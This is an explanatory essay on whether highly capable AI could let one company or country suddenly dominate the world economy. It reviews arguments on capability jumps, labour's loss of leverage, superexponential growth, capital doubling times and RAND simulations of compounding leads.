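# Could control of the economy shift suddenly to whoever operates a highly capable AI? The evidence on abrupt and gradual automation

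## The claim and the steps it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people would otherwise do by thinking, such as writing, programming or planning. It can also control robots to do some physical work. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable systems, which the industry calls frontier models. Building them takes a great deal of expensive compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI. Some writers worry that one company or state could get a system far better than anyone else's, use it to do work that now occupies hundreds of millions of people, and control most of the economy within a few years.

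Others expect AI to spread slowly enough for rivals to copy it, workers to change jobs and governments to adapt. The dispute is hard to follow because people on both sides tend to conflate three questions, even though a yes to one doesn't settle the others. The questions are whether AI ability jumps, whether automation spreads fast, and whether one party keeps the gains.

The operator is the company or state that runs an AI system and decides who may use it and for what. It need not have built the system. For example, a government that took over a company's data centres would immediately become the operator.

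Economic control can mean commanding most income or productive assets, or being able to deny others an input they cannot do without. Commanding most income is a very high bar. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a profile published by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that no country today earns more than about a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1 per cent. Walmart, the largest company by revenue, takes in about $680 billion a year, which is 0.6 per cent of the world output of $110 trillion. Even that overstates its share, since much of a shop's revenue goes to its suppliers.

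An operator with 3 per cent of world income could still have control through its power to withhold AI, provided its customers had no workable substitute. The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes advanced AI as a factor of production that its suppliers could withhold from a company they disliked, or from a whole country, which would then experience something like a national strike. The victim might struggle to prove it, because a supplier could quietly handicap the system without switching it off.

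### Five steps

For a jump in AI ability to end in control of the economy, five things have to happen:

1. AI ability jumps.
2. One operator has the lead, and rivals cannot match it soon.
3. The system replaces labour across much of the economy.
4. The operator keeps the gains and does not pass them on through competition.
5. It turns the gains into lasting assets before rivals or governments respond.

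A capability jump is a rise in what AI can do that is large compared with earlier progress over the same length of time, such as three years' worth of improvement in three months. Most writers have in mind a jump caused by AI doing AI research. Each system designs a better one, and progress speeds up without extra human researchers or compute. A single new method could also produce a jump.

How long a lead lasts depends on how quickly know-how spreads to rivals. Hadshar allows that competitors might also set off runaway progress soon after the leader does. The leader then stays ahead only if those competitors started far enough behind or if its own first burst of progress was big enough. If a rival releases an equally good open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, the leader loses its lead over everyone at once.

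A task is automated when machines take it over from people, which can happen long after a machine is able to do it. A system might read X-rays well for years before a hospital allows it to. The sums at stake are large. Hadshar estimates that pay for human work makes up around half of world output, roughly $50 trillion a year. Much of the discussion assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the work people can. Carvalho and some others use the term for cognitive work only, which leaves out plumbing, nursing and most other work done by hand. Tasks that resist automation could matter a good deal if production cannot do without them. Economists call such tasks weak links.

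Whether the operator keeps the gains depends mostly on competition. Two operators with equally good systems will undercut each other until the price is close to the running cost, and the savings will go to the businesses that buy the service and on to their customers. An operator with no comparable rival can charge nearly what the work is worth. Carvalho describes a delayed version of this, in which a firm cuts its workforce and rebuilds its operations around one supplier's AI before the price goes up.

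Even after two or three years of enormous profits, the operator would control the economy only if it had turned them into assets that outlast its technical lead, such as land, power stations, chip factories or stakes in other companies. Meanwhile, rivals would be copying its AI, and governments could tax it, use competition law against it or, as a last resort, nationalise it.

The full claim requires all five steps, so it is less likely to be true than any one of them. If each step had an 80% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five would be 0.8⁵, or about one in three. These numbers are invented, and the real odds of the later steps depend heavily on the size of the jump. An enormous jump would lengthen the lead and leave governments less time to respond, so someone who expects one can consistently think the remaining steps likely.

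### How the steps come apart

Automation could be abrupt even if AI ability rises smoothly, because many firms could find at about the same time that a machine has become cheaper than a worker. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, imagine a system in 2030 that does any junior employee's task 20 per cent faster and 10 per cent better, for $10,000 a year. Thousands of firms could decide to use such a system in the same budget round, though Drago and Laine expect most of them to stop hiring first and dismiss people later. Even then, if six suppliers sold such systems at similar prices, none of them would control the economy.

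Now suppose capability does jump, and one developer's model improves more in a month than it did in the previous two years. Two competitors work out how to match it within the quarter, and by the end of the year all three sell the result for little more than the cost of the chips and electricity. Customers benefit from the low prices, and the developer's unusually high profits last about a year.

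A single company could even gain control without a jump or fast automation, if it spent twenty years as the only affordable source of something that everyone slowly came to need.

### What people lose when nobody needs their work

Replacing labour would shift economic power as well as income. Nearly every adult has work to offer, and for most people it is the only economic asset of any size. Capital (factories, data centres and software, along with the money that pays for them) belongs to far fewer people. Drago and Laine argue that AI makes capital an increasingly general substitute for labour. Money already buys machines easily, but talent is harder to buy because very able people are rare, hard to recognise and often unwilling to do what a rich stranger wants. An AI system of the same ability is a file, and anyone with enough chips can run another copy. On their argument, returns to capital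 rise, returns to skill fall, and the labour share (the fraction of national income that goes to workers) shrinks.

The political half of the argument is that large projects have depended on people who could refuse to work on them, and an AI workforce would remove that check. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar calls labour a "nonseizable" good because a state can lock people up but cannot take their labour from them, and ultimately they can strike. People can also decline to take part in a particular project. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and running Amazon takes 1.5 million, so anyone with plans on that scale has had to offer terms that many others would accept.

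Carvalho argues that European elites of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries gave wealth and power to democratic states to prevent unrest, which threatened their safety and stopped production. They also had reason to support public schools and health care, because industry needed capable workers. Both motives weaken if machines can do the work.

Drago and Laine's title adapts an older idea, the resource curse. A government funded by oil or minerals has less reason to invest in its citizens than one funded by taxing them. The comparison supports the claim that the incentive weakens, but not that any particular outcome follows. They discuss Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 a head, according to figures from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births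 in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

Norway has done better than either, and Hadshar sees two possible reasons. The first is that Norway had strong democratic institutions before it had oil. If that explains the difference, other established democracies have reason for optimism. The second is that oil supplies only about 30 per cent of Norwegian state revenue, compared with roughly 70 per cent in the Gulf states. If that is what protected Norway, a country whose entire revenue comes from AI has little reason to expect the same outcome.

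Hadshar's interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, objected that pensioners and unemployed people vote, and that governments look after them although they produce nothing. Hadshar agreed that values matter here and expects some redistribution, but would not want to rely on it, because people who live on handouts have nothing to withhold if the state's intentions change. The treatment of pensioners today is also a poor guide to a country that needs no workers, because today's pensioners live among workers whose taxes and strikes still matter to the government.

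Workers could lose their leverage even without a single operator in control. Fifty competing AI companies could make human labour as worthless as one could, and the income would then go to owners of capital as a group, such as shareholders, landlords and chip makers. According to Carvalho, the concentration of the AI industry depends on how easily others can catch up with the leading models, but the break between owners and workers does not. The loss of leverage therefore concerns workers and owners in general, and the argument needs the second and fourth steps to reach a conclusion about one operator.

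### Where the idea comes from

The argument for a sudden jump in machine ability comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he considered a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, the machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". An earlier essay, Good (1962), described machines making giant strides in medicine every month and offering useful political and economic suggestions. The 1965 argument is about what machines could do and leaves open who would profit from it.

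In November 2008, the economist Robin Hanson described a version of this scenario centered on a company, during a blog debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that was later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson asked readers to imagine themselves as venture capitalists with a business plan from a firm named UberTool. The firm would use its tools to improve its tools, sell a few minor patents along the way, and keep the main improvements to itself. It would emerge only when its costs were so low that it could "enter and dominate most industries". The plan includes nearly all the steps in the claim, although UberTool's advantage comes from better tools and the plan does not mention operating without workers.

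Hanson told the story to cast doubt on it. Hanson thought the nearest real case was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968 but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that human inventors don't change their own brains, while an AI able to redesign itself could use each improvement to help make the next.

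Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than that exchange suggests. Hanson listed conditions that widen a winner's lead, such as designs that depend on a few crucial choices and early wins that make later wins easier, and conditions that narrow it, such as leaks of information, shared standards and dependence on outside suppliers. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added another factor, how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input.

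Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) named the extreme form of the lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead, in technology and otherwise, large enough to permit complete world domination. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the lead required depends on circumstances, since a technology that would have conquered the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today. A decisive strategic advantage is also harder to achieve than economic control, because an operator could collect most of the world's income and still be unable to defeat a single army. The research organisation RAND uses a narrower term, decisive economic advantage, for an economic lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore balance.

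More recent work by Carvalho, Drago and Laine, and Hadshar still allows for a sudden shift, but it focuses much more on labour and the institutions that depend on it.

### Sudden or slow, company or country

In a sudden takeover, an operator goes from being one large organisation among many to controlling the economy within a few years, before courts, legislatures and competitors can act. This requires the capability jump, but wealth could also concentrate slowly without it. Owners' share of income could rise by a percentage point a year for decades while AI companies bought up their suppliers and customers, and nobody would have to plan it. Carvalho expects power to accumulate mostly in this unplanned way, through step-by-step adaptation to AI. Drago and Laine leave open whether most people would lose their power gradually or suddenly. Hadshar separates the economic routes, fast or slow,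 from outright power grabs, in which somebody uses AI to seize a government.

It also matters whether the leader is a company or a country. A state can tax a company, break it up or take it over. A large country has an army and a tax base, and it may start with a share of world output that no company approaches. A country can lead even if none of its companies dominates. Five American developers might compete away their profits at home and still leave the rest of the world dependent on American AI. Carvalho foresees America's allies becoming dependent in this way if AGI needs huge investment and they leave that investment to American companies. Their governments would also find it hard to tax these companies, which could book their profits in tax havens.

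A company and its country can also gain control together. In Hadshar's illustrative scenario, a company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029, and its competitors, some of them Chinese, begin to do the same within months. The US government puts all American AI development under one council, where Apex secures three of the nine seats and supplies the advisory systems that the other members rely on. By 2035 the American economy has tripled, other countries have stagnated, and executives from Apex and one other company steer the council's decisions. The United States formally controls the economy, but a few executives control it in practice. In Hadshar's most extreme economic outcome, "outgrowing the world", a company or a country grows faster than everyone else for long enough to end up with nearly everything.

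## Growth arguments that a leader could outgrow everyone else

A country or company could do what Hadshar calls outgrowing the world without attacking anyone. Other countries and companies might even get richer while their share of the world economy shrank to almost nothing. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, examines this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the similar possibility of a second Great Divergence. In the first, industrialising countries pulled away from the rest.

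### Why growth would have to keep speeding up

Two economies that grow exponentially, meaning at a constant percentage rate, keep the same relative size if their rates are equal. If American output is eight times British output and both grow by 3 per cent a year, American output will still be eight times British output in a century. In superexponential growth, the percentage rate rises over time. If it rises with the size of the economy, the larger economy grows faster than the smaller one, and the ratio between them increases.

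Davidson expects AGI to have this effect because it would let an economy manufacture its own labour. He counts robots that do physical work as part of AGI. Today a country that doubled its factories would have nobody to staff the new ones. With AGI, it could spend its output on chips and robots, which would produce more output to spend on more of them. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

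His charts use the equation Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t), where Y0 is an economy's starting size, t is time, and k is a constant. The economy's growth rate at any moment is k times its current output. If k is 0.01 and time is measured in years, an economy of size 2 initially grows at 2 per cent a year, and an economy of size 1 at 1 per cent.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
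| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

After 49 years the smaller economy has not quite doubled, while the larger is 50 times its original size. Both follow the same curve, with the smaller one 50 years behind. The equation gives the larger economy infinite output in year 50, so it can only describe a period before energy, land or something else runs short.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives an example in which a constant lead in time produces a growing lead in output. Each economy follows E(t) = e^(t²), and the leader is one unit of time ahead. The leader's economy is then e^(2t+1) times as large as the other's, which is about 20 times at t = 1 and about 150 times at t = 2. Davidson gives a version with more familiar numbers. A country whose economy is 50 per cent larger than its rival's is 14 years ahead at today's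 growth of 3 per cent. If it is still 14 years ahead when output doubles every two years, it is seven doublings ahead, so its economy is 128 times as large.

None of these curves comes from data, and automation alone might not produce one. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could copy itself with American production methods from 2017. It would double roughly every year. Because that rate is constant, two automated economies would keep their relative sizes. A two-year head start would give the leader four times the production, and the ratio would stay at four. For the ratio to reach 128, technology would have to keep improving as the economy grew. Binder expects such improvement within a few doublings.

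Growth would also be slower in the first few years. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a longer treatment of the subject, Binder writes that the American economy makes too many consumer goods and services and too little machinery and raw metal to switch straight to rapid growth. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. A leader with a two-year head start at that stage would produce well under four times as much as its rival.

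### Trade, copying and other ways to keep up

The first of four objections Davidson considers concerns trade. His equation treats each economy as if it made everything it used. Countries that trade with one another behave more like a single economy, so the relevant size is that of the trading bloc. If the United States, which produces a quarter of world output, stopped trading with other countries while they kept trading among themselves, they would outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc must start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. It could then refuse to trade and still grow faster, which would put it in a strong position to insist on deals that preserved its lead.

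Reaching half of world output would be a large step for any one country. Davidson's precedent is Britain, whose share rose from about 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900. If AI multiplied American output by eight relative to everyone else's, the American share would rise from 25 per cent to a little over 70, and the same factor would give China two thirds. But Britain took four centuries and never came near half, so its rise is weak evidence that another country could pass that mark within a few years. An alliance would start closer to half. Davidson's rounded figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5 per cent, though the total would fall below half without Australia.

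No country is self-sufficient, however. Chip production involves many steps in different countries, and a United States without access to the Dutch company ASML would have to rediscover what ASML knows about making chip-printing machines. Davidson replies that a leader could accept a temporary loss. In his example, the United States has more than half of world output and suddenly stops trading. Output everywhere falls to a third of its former level, so the American share is unchanged. The United States could also withdraw from trade gradually, and if output were doubling every year or faster, it would soon recover what it lost.

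The example works because everyone loses the same proportion of output. Suppose instead that the leader starts with 60 per cent of world output and falls to a third of its former level, while the others keep trading with each other and lose only half of theirs. The two sides then produce the same amount, and the leader has lost its majority.

Davidson finds the most convincing objection to be that followers can copy the leader. The leader has to discover each new technology, while followers can buy the product and take it apart. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods, partly by adopting technology that already existed. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model on training techniques from American companies. Davidson thinks that even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of how performance improved with more computing, made it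 much easier for others to build similar systems.

Superexponential growth widens a lead only if the advantages of having a large economy stay within the country. Suppose we change his equation slightly, so that knowledge spreads freely enough for each country's growth rate to depend on the size of the world economy instead of its own. The two economies in the table would then grow at the same rate, and the ratio between them would stay at 2 however fast they grew.

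Companies in the leading country would have good reasons to share those advantages with other countries. AI is most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of those are abroad. In Davidson's example, American AI systems tell German workers how to make better robots in German factories, and those robots build the next generation there. If several American suppliers competed for the work, German firms might keep most of the gain. To stop the technology spreading, the US government would have to ban sales that make the United States richer, and Chinese suppliers might win those customers.

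Davidson sees two ways this might happen. The United States and its allies might extend their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. Or a small group might seize power and use obedient AI systems to run the government and much of the economy.

Blocking sales already has a small precedent. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026. Partly in response, the British government began to assess what losing access to American models would cost. The episode shows that a government can cut off foreign customers at short notice, but keeping them cut off for years against the wishes of its own companies would be much harder.

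Copying also takes time, which helps the leader if progress is very fast. Suppose the leader makes ten years' worth of progress every year and a follower needs 18 months to take a machine apart and build its own version. By then the machine is 15 years out of date at the old pace of progress. A follower with AI nearly as good as the leader's could copy much faster, so this advantage depends on how far behind the followers' AI is. RAND has built simulations of when such a lead widens and when it closes.

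The last objection is that people might refuse to join a bloc that aims to outgrow everyone else, because it would set a precedent for excluding some of them later. If 51 of 100 people with equal shares of the economy form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Davidson replies that people take such risks in coups, and that AI might let members make binding promises never to split. He puts more weight on two other replies. Members might share an ideology that no smaller group would rally around in the same way, and a single country has a government that can stop part of it from breaking away. The reply about government does not apply to an alliance, which has no government above it.

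Davidson thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading, but he doesn't know whether any country would do so. He also assumes that robots can do physical work, that growth keeps accelerating until output doubles every couple of years, and that other countries let this happen. He deliberately leaves out military intervention. A nuclear-armed rival whose share of world output was shrinking might threaten to use its weapons while the threat still worked.

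### Unclaimed resources

Davidson separately argues that a leader could take resources that nobody owns yet, such as the high seas and, above all, solar energy in space. This argument does not depend on one economy growing faster than another. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest of the solar system would have far more energy than all the others combined.

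This might not increase the leader's share. A country with 60 per cent of world output might get 60 per cent of the new resources, particularly if other countries saw what was at stake and went after their own. Its share would rise only if being first, or somewhat bigger, let it take nearly everything. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that being first might do this, because latecomers would have to lift their equipment out of the Earth's gravity, while the first country would already have industry in space.

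Even a proportional division could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose better technology raised the United States to 90 per cent of world output, and it then claimed 90 per cent of the solar system's resources. Other countries would eventually catch up in technology as it approached its physical limits, but they would still have far fewer resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with Russia, which expanded its territory fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better weapons, and still draws power from that land. They add that other countries would be more likely to step in early if international law clearly forbade such seizures.

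### Could a single company do it?

People now argue publicly about whether one company might outgrow everyone else. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker claimed that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said the firm "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic denied it. According to Kahn, Amodei replied that AI does tend to concentrate economic power because it needs so much compute, but that this is very different from expecting only one or a few companies to exist.

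It is easier for a company than for a country to avoid deals that help its rivals, because a company decides for itself what to sell. Davidson also thinks that copying would be less of a problem for a company. But a company would start from a tiny share of the world economy and would have to make up the difference.

A leader would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. Davidson imagines a company that automates AI research before anyone else and makes a burst of progress as a result. The company then buys most of the world's AI compute, either because its demonstrations attract more investment or its better software gets more out of each chip. It might also lobby for favourable rules or sabotage its competitors. Once AI did most of the world's cognitive work, a company with this monopoly would control nearly all of that work.

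The company would also need more than half of the world's physical capital, since cognitive work alone doesn't make steel or move freight. Davidson puts the existing stock at about $400 trillion, or four times annual world output. No company could buy that much. Even $1 trillion a year, which is more than the biggest investors spend, would be far too little. The five largest American technology firms together spent $380 billion on capital in 2025, and *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) cites forecasts of about twice that for 2026.

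The company's machines would therefore have to build more machines before a rival developed comparable AI. Davidson generously assumes the company has $1 trillion of suitable capital and a nine-month lead. If that capital doubled every month, it would grow to $512 trillion ($1 trillion × 2⁹), more than the $400 trillion everyone else owns. But Davidson first estimated that capital would double about once a year just after AGI. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to about $1.7 trillion in nine months, less than half a per cent of what everyone else owns. To overtake them, the company would need to keep its monopoly for more than eight and a half years, even if nobody else built anything in that time.

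Binder's figures are close to the slower estimate. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a doubling time of nine months to 1.2 years, depending on how intensively the factories run. This assumes present technology and allows for construction delays and costlier resources. Even if it doubled every nine months, the company would finish with $2 trillion. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, which Binder treats as about the best current practice, and five of the nine doublings would have to happen in that time.

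Robot production is not growing close to that pace either. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that output has been doubling about every three years on average across kinds of robot. The supply of high-precision reducers, a type of gearing, currently limits production of humanoid robots to roughly 500,000 a year.

Monthly doubling would therefore require machines very different from today's. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week under ideal conditions, so physics allows complicated things to copy themselves quickly. They acknowledge that fruit flies don't face constraints such as property rights and planning approval. The comparison also doesn't show how long engineers would need to build something similar.

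After publishing the calculation, Davidson added a note saying the company case is more plausible than he had first thought. He had based the doubling time on the AI available when AGI first arrives. He now thinks he should have used the much more capable AI that would exist after rapid software progress, if AI research can speed itself up. The company could use that AI to design machines that copy themselves faster, while rivals were still catching up. He doesn't give a new doubling time. He considers it plausible but unlikely that a company would outgrow the world.

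### Managing half the world economy

A company that owned half of the world's capital would have to manage it. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central authority could direct a whole economy, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people who know their local circumstances. A shopkeeper, for example, knows what the neighbourhood buys, but much of this local knowledge is hard to write down or goes out of date before it reaches headquarters.

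Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens this limit in two ways. It turns local knowledge into data that a company can store centrally, and it increases the amount of information that headquarters can process. Their model has a headquarters and N local managers, and headquarters can keep track of only K of the managers' operations. Coordination multiplies the value of an investment by λ. A manager working without headquarters could still realise a fraction α of that investment's uncoordinated value. If the managers are alike, central ownership is sure to produce more whenever

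λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 shops and α = 0.2, if headquarters can keep track of only ten shops, coordination has to multiply the value of investment by about 12 before the formula guarantees that central ownership is better. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 100, a factor of about 1.2 is enough.

Some of this happened in retailing before modern AI. In the 1980s the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used software at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. The market share of the four largest American retailers has risen from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to more than 40 per cent today. Heavy users of information technology have also tended to grow larger. Such trends can have other causes, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that the trends may not predict the effects of much stronger AI.

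Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also consider reasons why decisions might stay local. In some jobs, people still read faces and handle rare cases better than machines. Messages take time to travel, so a local system can sometimes react faster than a distant one. The law may require a human doctor or pilot, or forbid a merger that would save money. They expect the technical obstacles to affect a shrinking part of the economy.

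Their model supports a forecast of larger firms and more concentrated industries, but not of one firm that owns everything. If five rivals had similar AI, all five could grow larger. A single owner would need some further advantage. A reader's comment on the essay *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* suggests that copies of the same AI might coordinate better with each other than with a competitor's systems, so the organisation with the most copies would work most smoothly. That is a guess, but if it were right, the usual friction inside very large organisations would do less to protect smaller ones.

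### Suppliers, customers and governments

Another objection is that AGI will need many different firms. A leading developer depends on investors for money, on cloud companies for data centres and on chip makers for hardware. Its customers need other businesses to adapt the AI to hospitals, law firms or factories. All of these can demand a share of the profits, and some can refuse to cooperate. Serving customers would also take compute that the developer might rather use to improve its AI.

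This objection is strong if the company's lead is short, but much weaker if the lead lasts for years. If a competitor is six months behind, ASML can turn down a bad offer from the leader and wait. If the nearest competitor is several years behind, waiting is expensive, and the leader may have time to buy its suppliers or learn to do without them. Sufficiently capable AI could also take over the work of adapting itself to each customer. The objection is weak against the claim that one country could outgrow the rest of the world, because many of the investors, cloud companies and software firms may be in the same country as the leading company.

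Governments are probably the larger obstacle. Davidson points out that they would have strong security reasons to intervene, since a company with that much industry could use it to make weapons. A government could refuse the permits and electricity grid connections the company would need. He expects the company to lobby, fight competition cases in court and make officials dependent on its services. Court cases can easily last longer than nine months. But governments can also act faster than that. According to Binder, the United States restricted exports of Fable 5 within days of its release. Stopping a domestic company that runs part of the government's own work would be a harder decision.

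*On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* argues that a company or state becomes dominant if it gains power faster than those it threatens can notice, agree on a response and carry it out. Napoleon's France and Nazi Germany both expanded quickly at first, then slowed and gave their enemies time to combine. The coalition against Germany included both the United States and the Soviet Union. A transition to superhuman AI that took ten years would leave plenty of time to form a coalition. Even in Davidson's nine-month case, the growth would be hard to miss. After five monthly doublings, the company would own $32 trillion of factories and machines, worth more than a year of American output, and it would still need nearly four more months to overtake the rest of the world.

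## Simulations of when an early lead widens or closes

Davidson's curves show how a lead grows on the assumption that the larger economy always grows faster. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND report, presents a model in which an early lead can either grow or fade, and runs it 4,000 times with different assumptions. The model is meant to show when a leader gains a decisive economic advantage, RAND's term for a lead that compounds, however small it is. A large lead that is shrinking would not count. A country could have this advantage without using it to coerce anyone, and a big enough outside shock could still end it.

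### How the model works

The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, which can be countries or blocs. Sytsma tracks three gaps between them: how much better the leader's technology is (x), how much more widely it uses AI (z), and how much more hardware it has to run AI on (h). Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio. A gap of 0 means the two are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. The gaps change each year as follows, where y is the gap in income per person:

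- change in x = φ + λx·x + β·z
- change in z = ξ + λz·z + ρ·x − τ·(z − h)
- change in h = ψ + λh·h + μ·y

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which lasts for some months and then fades. The λ terms describe how each gap affects its own growth. If λ is negative, the gap tends to close because the follower copies the technology, adopts similar systems or builds its own data centres. For example, if λx is −0.14 and nothing else affects the technology gap, it halves in about five years. If λx is positive, the gap widens by itself because the leader's better AI helps it to build better AI.

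The other terms connect the gaps. β measures how much AI systems improve from the data and experience that daily use produces. ρ measures how much use increases when technology improves. μ measures how much hardware increases when income rises. The τ term applies only when the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware allows (z greater than h). It then limits deployment, so the leader learns only from the AI it can run.

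Income also depends on ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines. Sytsma runs the model with two kinds of capital market. When capital adjusts fast, investment follows productivity immediately, and the income gap is x + z. When it adjusts slowly, only 70 per cent of a productivity lead shows up in income at first, and the rest arrives as the leader builds more capital. Slow adjustment gives the follower more time, but it can't close a gap that AI use and research keep widening.

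### Two ways a lead can grow

The simplest way for an early lead to widen is for AI to improve itself. In this model, any self-improvement (a positive λx) makes the lead grow, whether hardware is scarce or plentiful and whether capital adjusts fast or slowly. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion, using Good's phrase.

A lead can also grow when λx is negative and technology spreads to the follower. If there is enough hardware, the condition is

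βρ > λxλz.

The left side is the strength of a loop in which using AI improves the technology and better technology leads to more use. The right side is the combined tendency of the two gaps to close. In Sytsma's "development flywheel" example, β and ρ are both 0.9, and λx and λz are both −0.2. The left side is 0.81 and the right side is 0.04, so the lead grows. If both gaps start at 0.1, copying closes the technology gap at a rate of 0.02 a year while learning widens it at 0.09. The deployment gap changes at the same rates, so both gaps double about once a year for as long as the hardware lasts. In the "scaling wall" example, the left side is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 and the right side is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, so the lead fades.

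When hardware is scarce, the leader can use more AI only by building more data centres, and it pays for them out of its extra income. The lead then grows if

βμ > λx(λh + μ).

In a third example, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4, μ is 0.05 and every λ is −0.15. The lead would grow if hardware were plentiful, since 0.08 is more than 0.0225, but it fades when hardware is scarce, since 0.01 is less than 0.015. Scarcity doesn't always help the follower, though. In the flywheel example, where μ is 0.1, the lead grows even when hardware is scarce (0.09 against 0.02). Sytsma calls this a hardware moat, because the shortage protects whichever side can afford to build more hardware.

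This matters for the objection that followers can copy the leader. In a shorter essay also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma argues that the success of DeepSeek's R1 shows that a rival can close a gap in AI ability, but doesn't show that it can close a gap in data centres or in how widely businesses use AI.

### Results of the 4,000 runs

Each run covers 20 years. The head start lasts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and capital adjusts either fast or slowly. Sytsma draws most of the other values at random from a range, with every value in the range equally likely. Some ranges are based on evidence, such as the one for λz, which uses the four years it took smartphones to go from 10 to 50 per cent of users. β and ρ have no precedent, so Sytsma lets them take any value between 0 and 1.

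In 20 to 24 per cent of runs, depending on the head start and the speed of capital, the two economies converge. In the rest the lead keeps growing. Sytsma counts separately the runs in which the leader's income per person reaches a hundred times the follower's within 20 years:

| Head start | Hundredfold gap, fast capital | Hundredfold gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
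| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

A leader that started level with a follower would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to open a hundredfold gap in 20 years. If the two had equal populations, the leader would then produce 99 per cent of their combined output. If it spent a tenth of its income on AI hardware, one year of that spending would equal ten years of the follower's total output.

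Of the 2,024 runs that reached this point, 96 per cent had self-improving AI. Those took about ten years on average, and the fastest took about three. The other 82 runs took a median of about 14.5 years. The main force was reinvestment in hardware in 80 of them and the flywheel in the other two.

The flywheel is rare because the leader usually runs short of computing capacity as AI use spreads, and the slower reinvestment loop takes over. Sytsma attributes the rarity to the narrow conditions the flywheel needs, but the formula isn't hard to satisfy. With values drawn from these ranges, βρ exceeds λxλz in about 86 per cent of the cases where λx is negative.

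### What the percentages mean

The percentages in the table depend heavily on the range for λx, so they don't show that there is roughly an even chance of a hundredfold gap. The range runs from −0.30 to 0.50. Since 62.5 per cent of it is above zero, about 62.5 per cent of the runs assume self-improving AI from the start.

About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of those (roughly 78 per cent) reached a hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so did (between 5 and 6 per cent). If only a quarter of the runs had assumed self-improvement, the overall share would have been about 24 per cent instead of 51. The model therefore gives some information about the effects of self-improving AI, but it can't be used to estimate how likely such AI is.

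The top of the range is partly a guess. Sytsma starts from estimates by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of how much automated AI research might speed up software progress, and uses a fourfold speed-up. He then assumes that half of software progress matters for technology in general and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after rivals copy what they can. That gives 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.50. If the leader kept only a tenth of the speed-up, the same calculation would give about 0.21, and 41 per cent of the range would be above zero.

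About 80 per cent of runs diverge, but a growing lead can still be small. In the runs where the lead keeps growing but stays below a hundredfold, the leader is on average only 1.3 times as rich per person after 20 years. Every run with a positive λx diverges, so the 20 per cent or so that converge must all come from the roughly 37.5 per cent without self-improvement, which means that more than half of that group converges.

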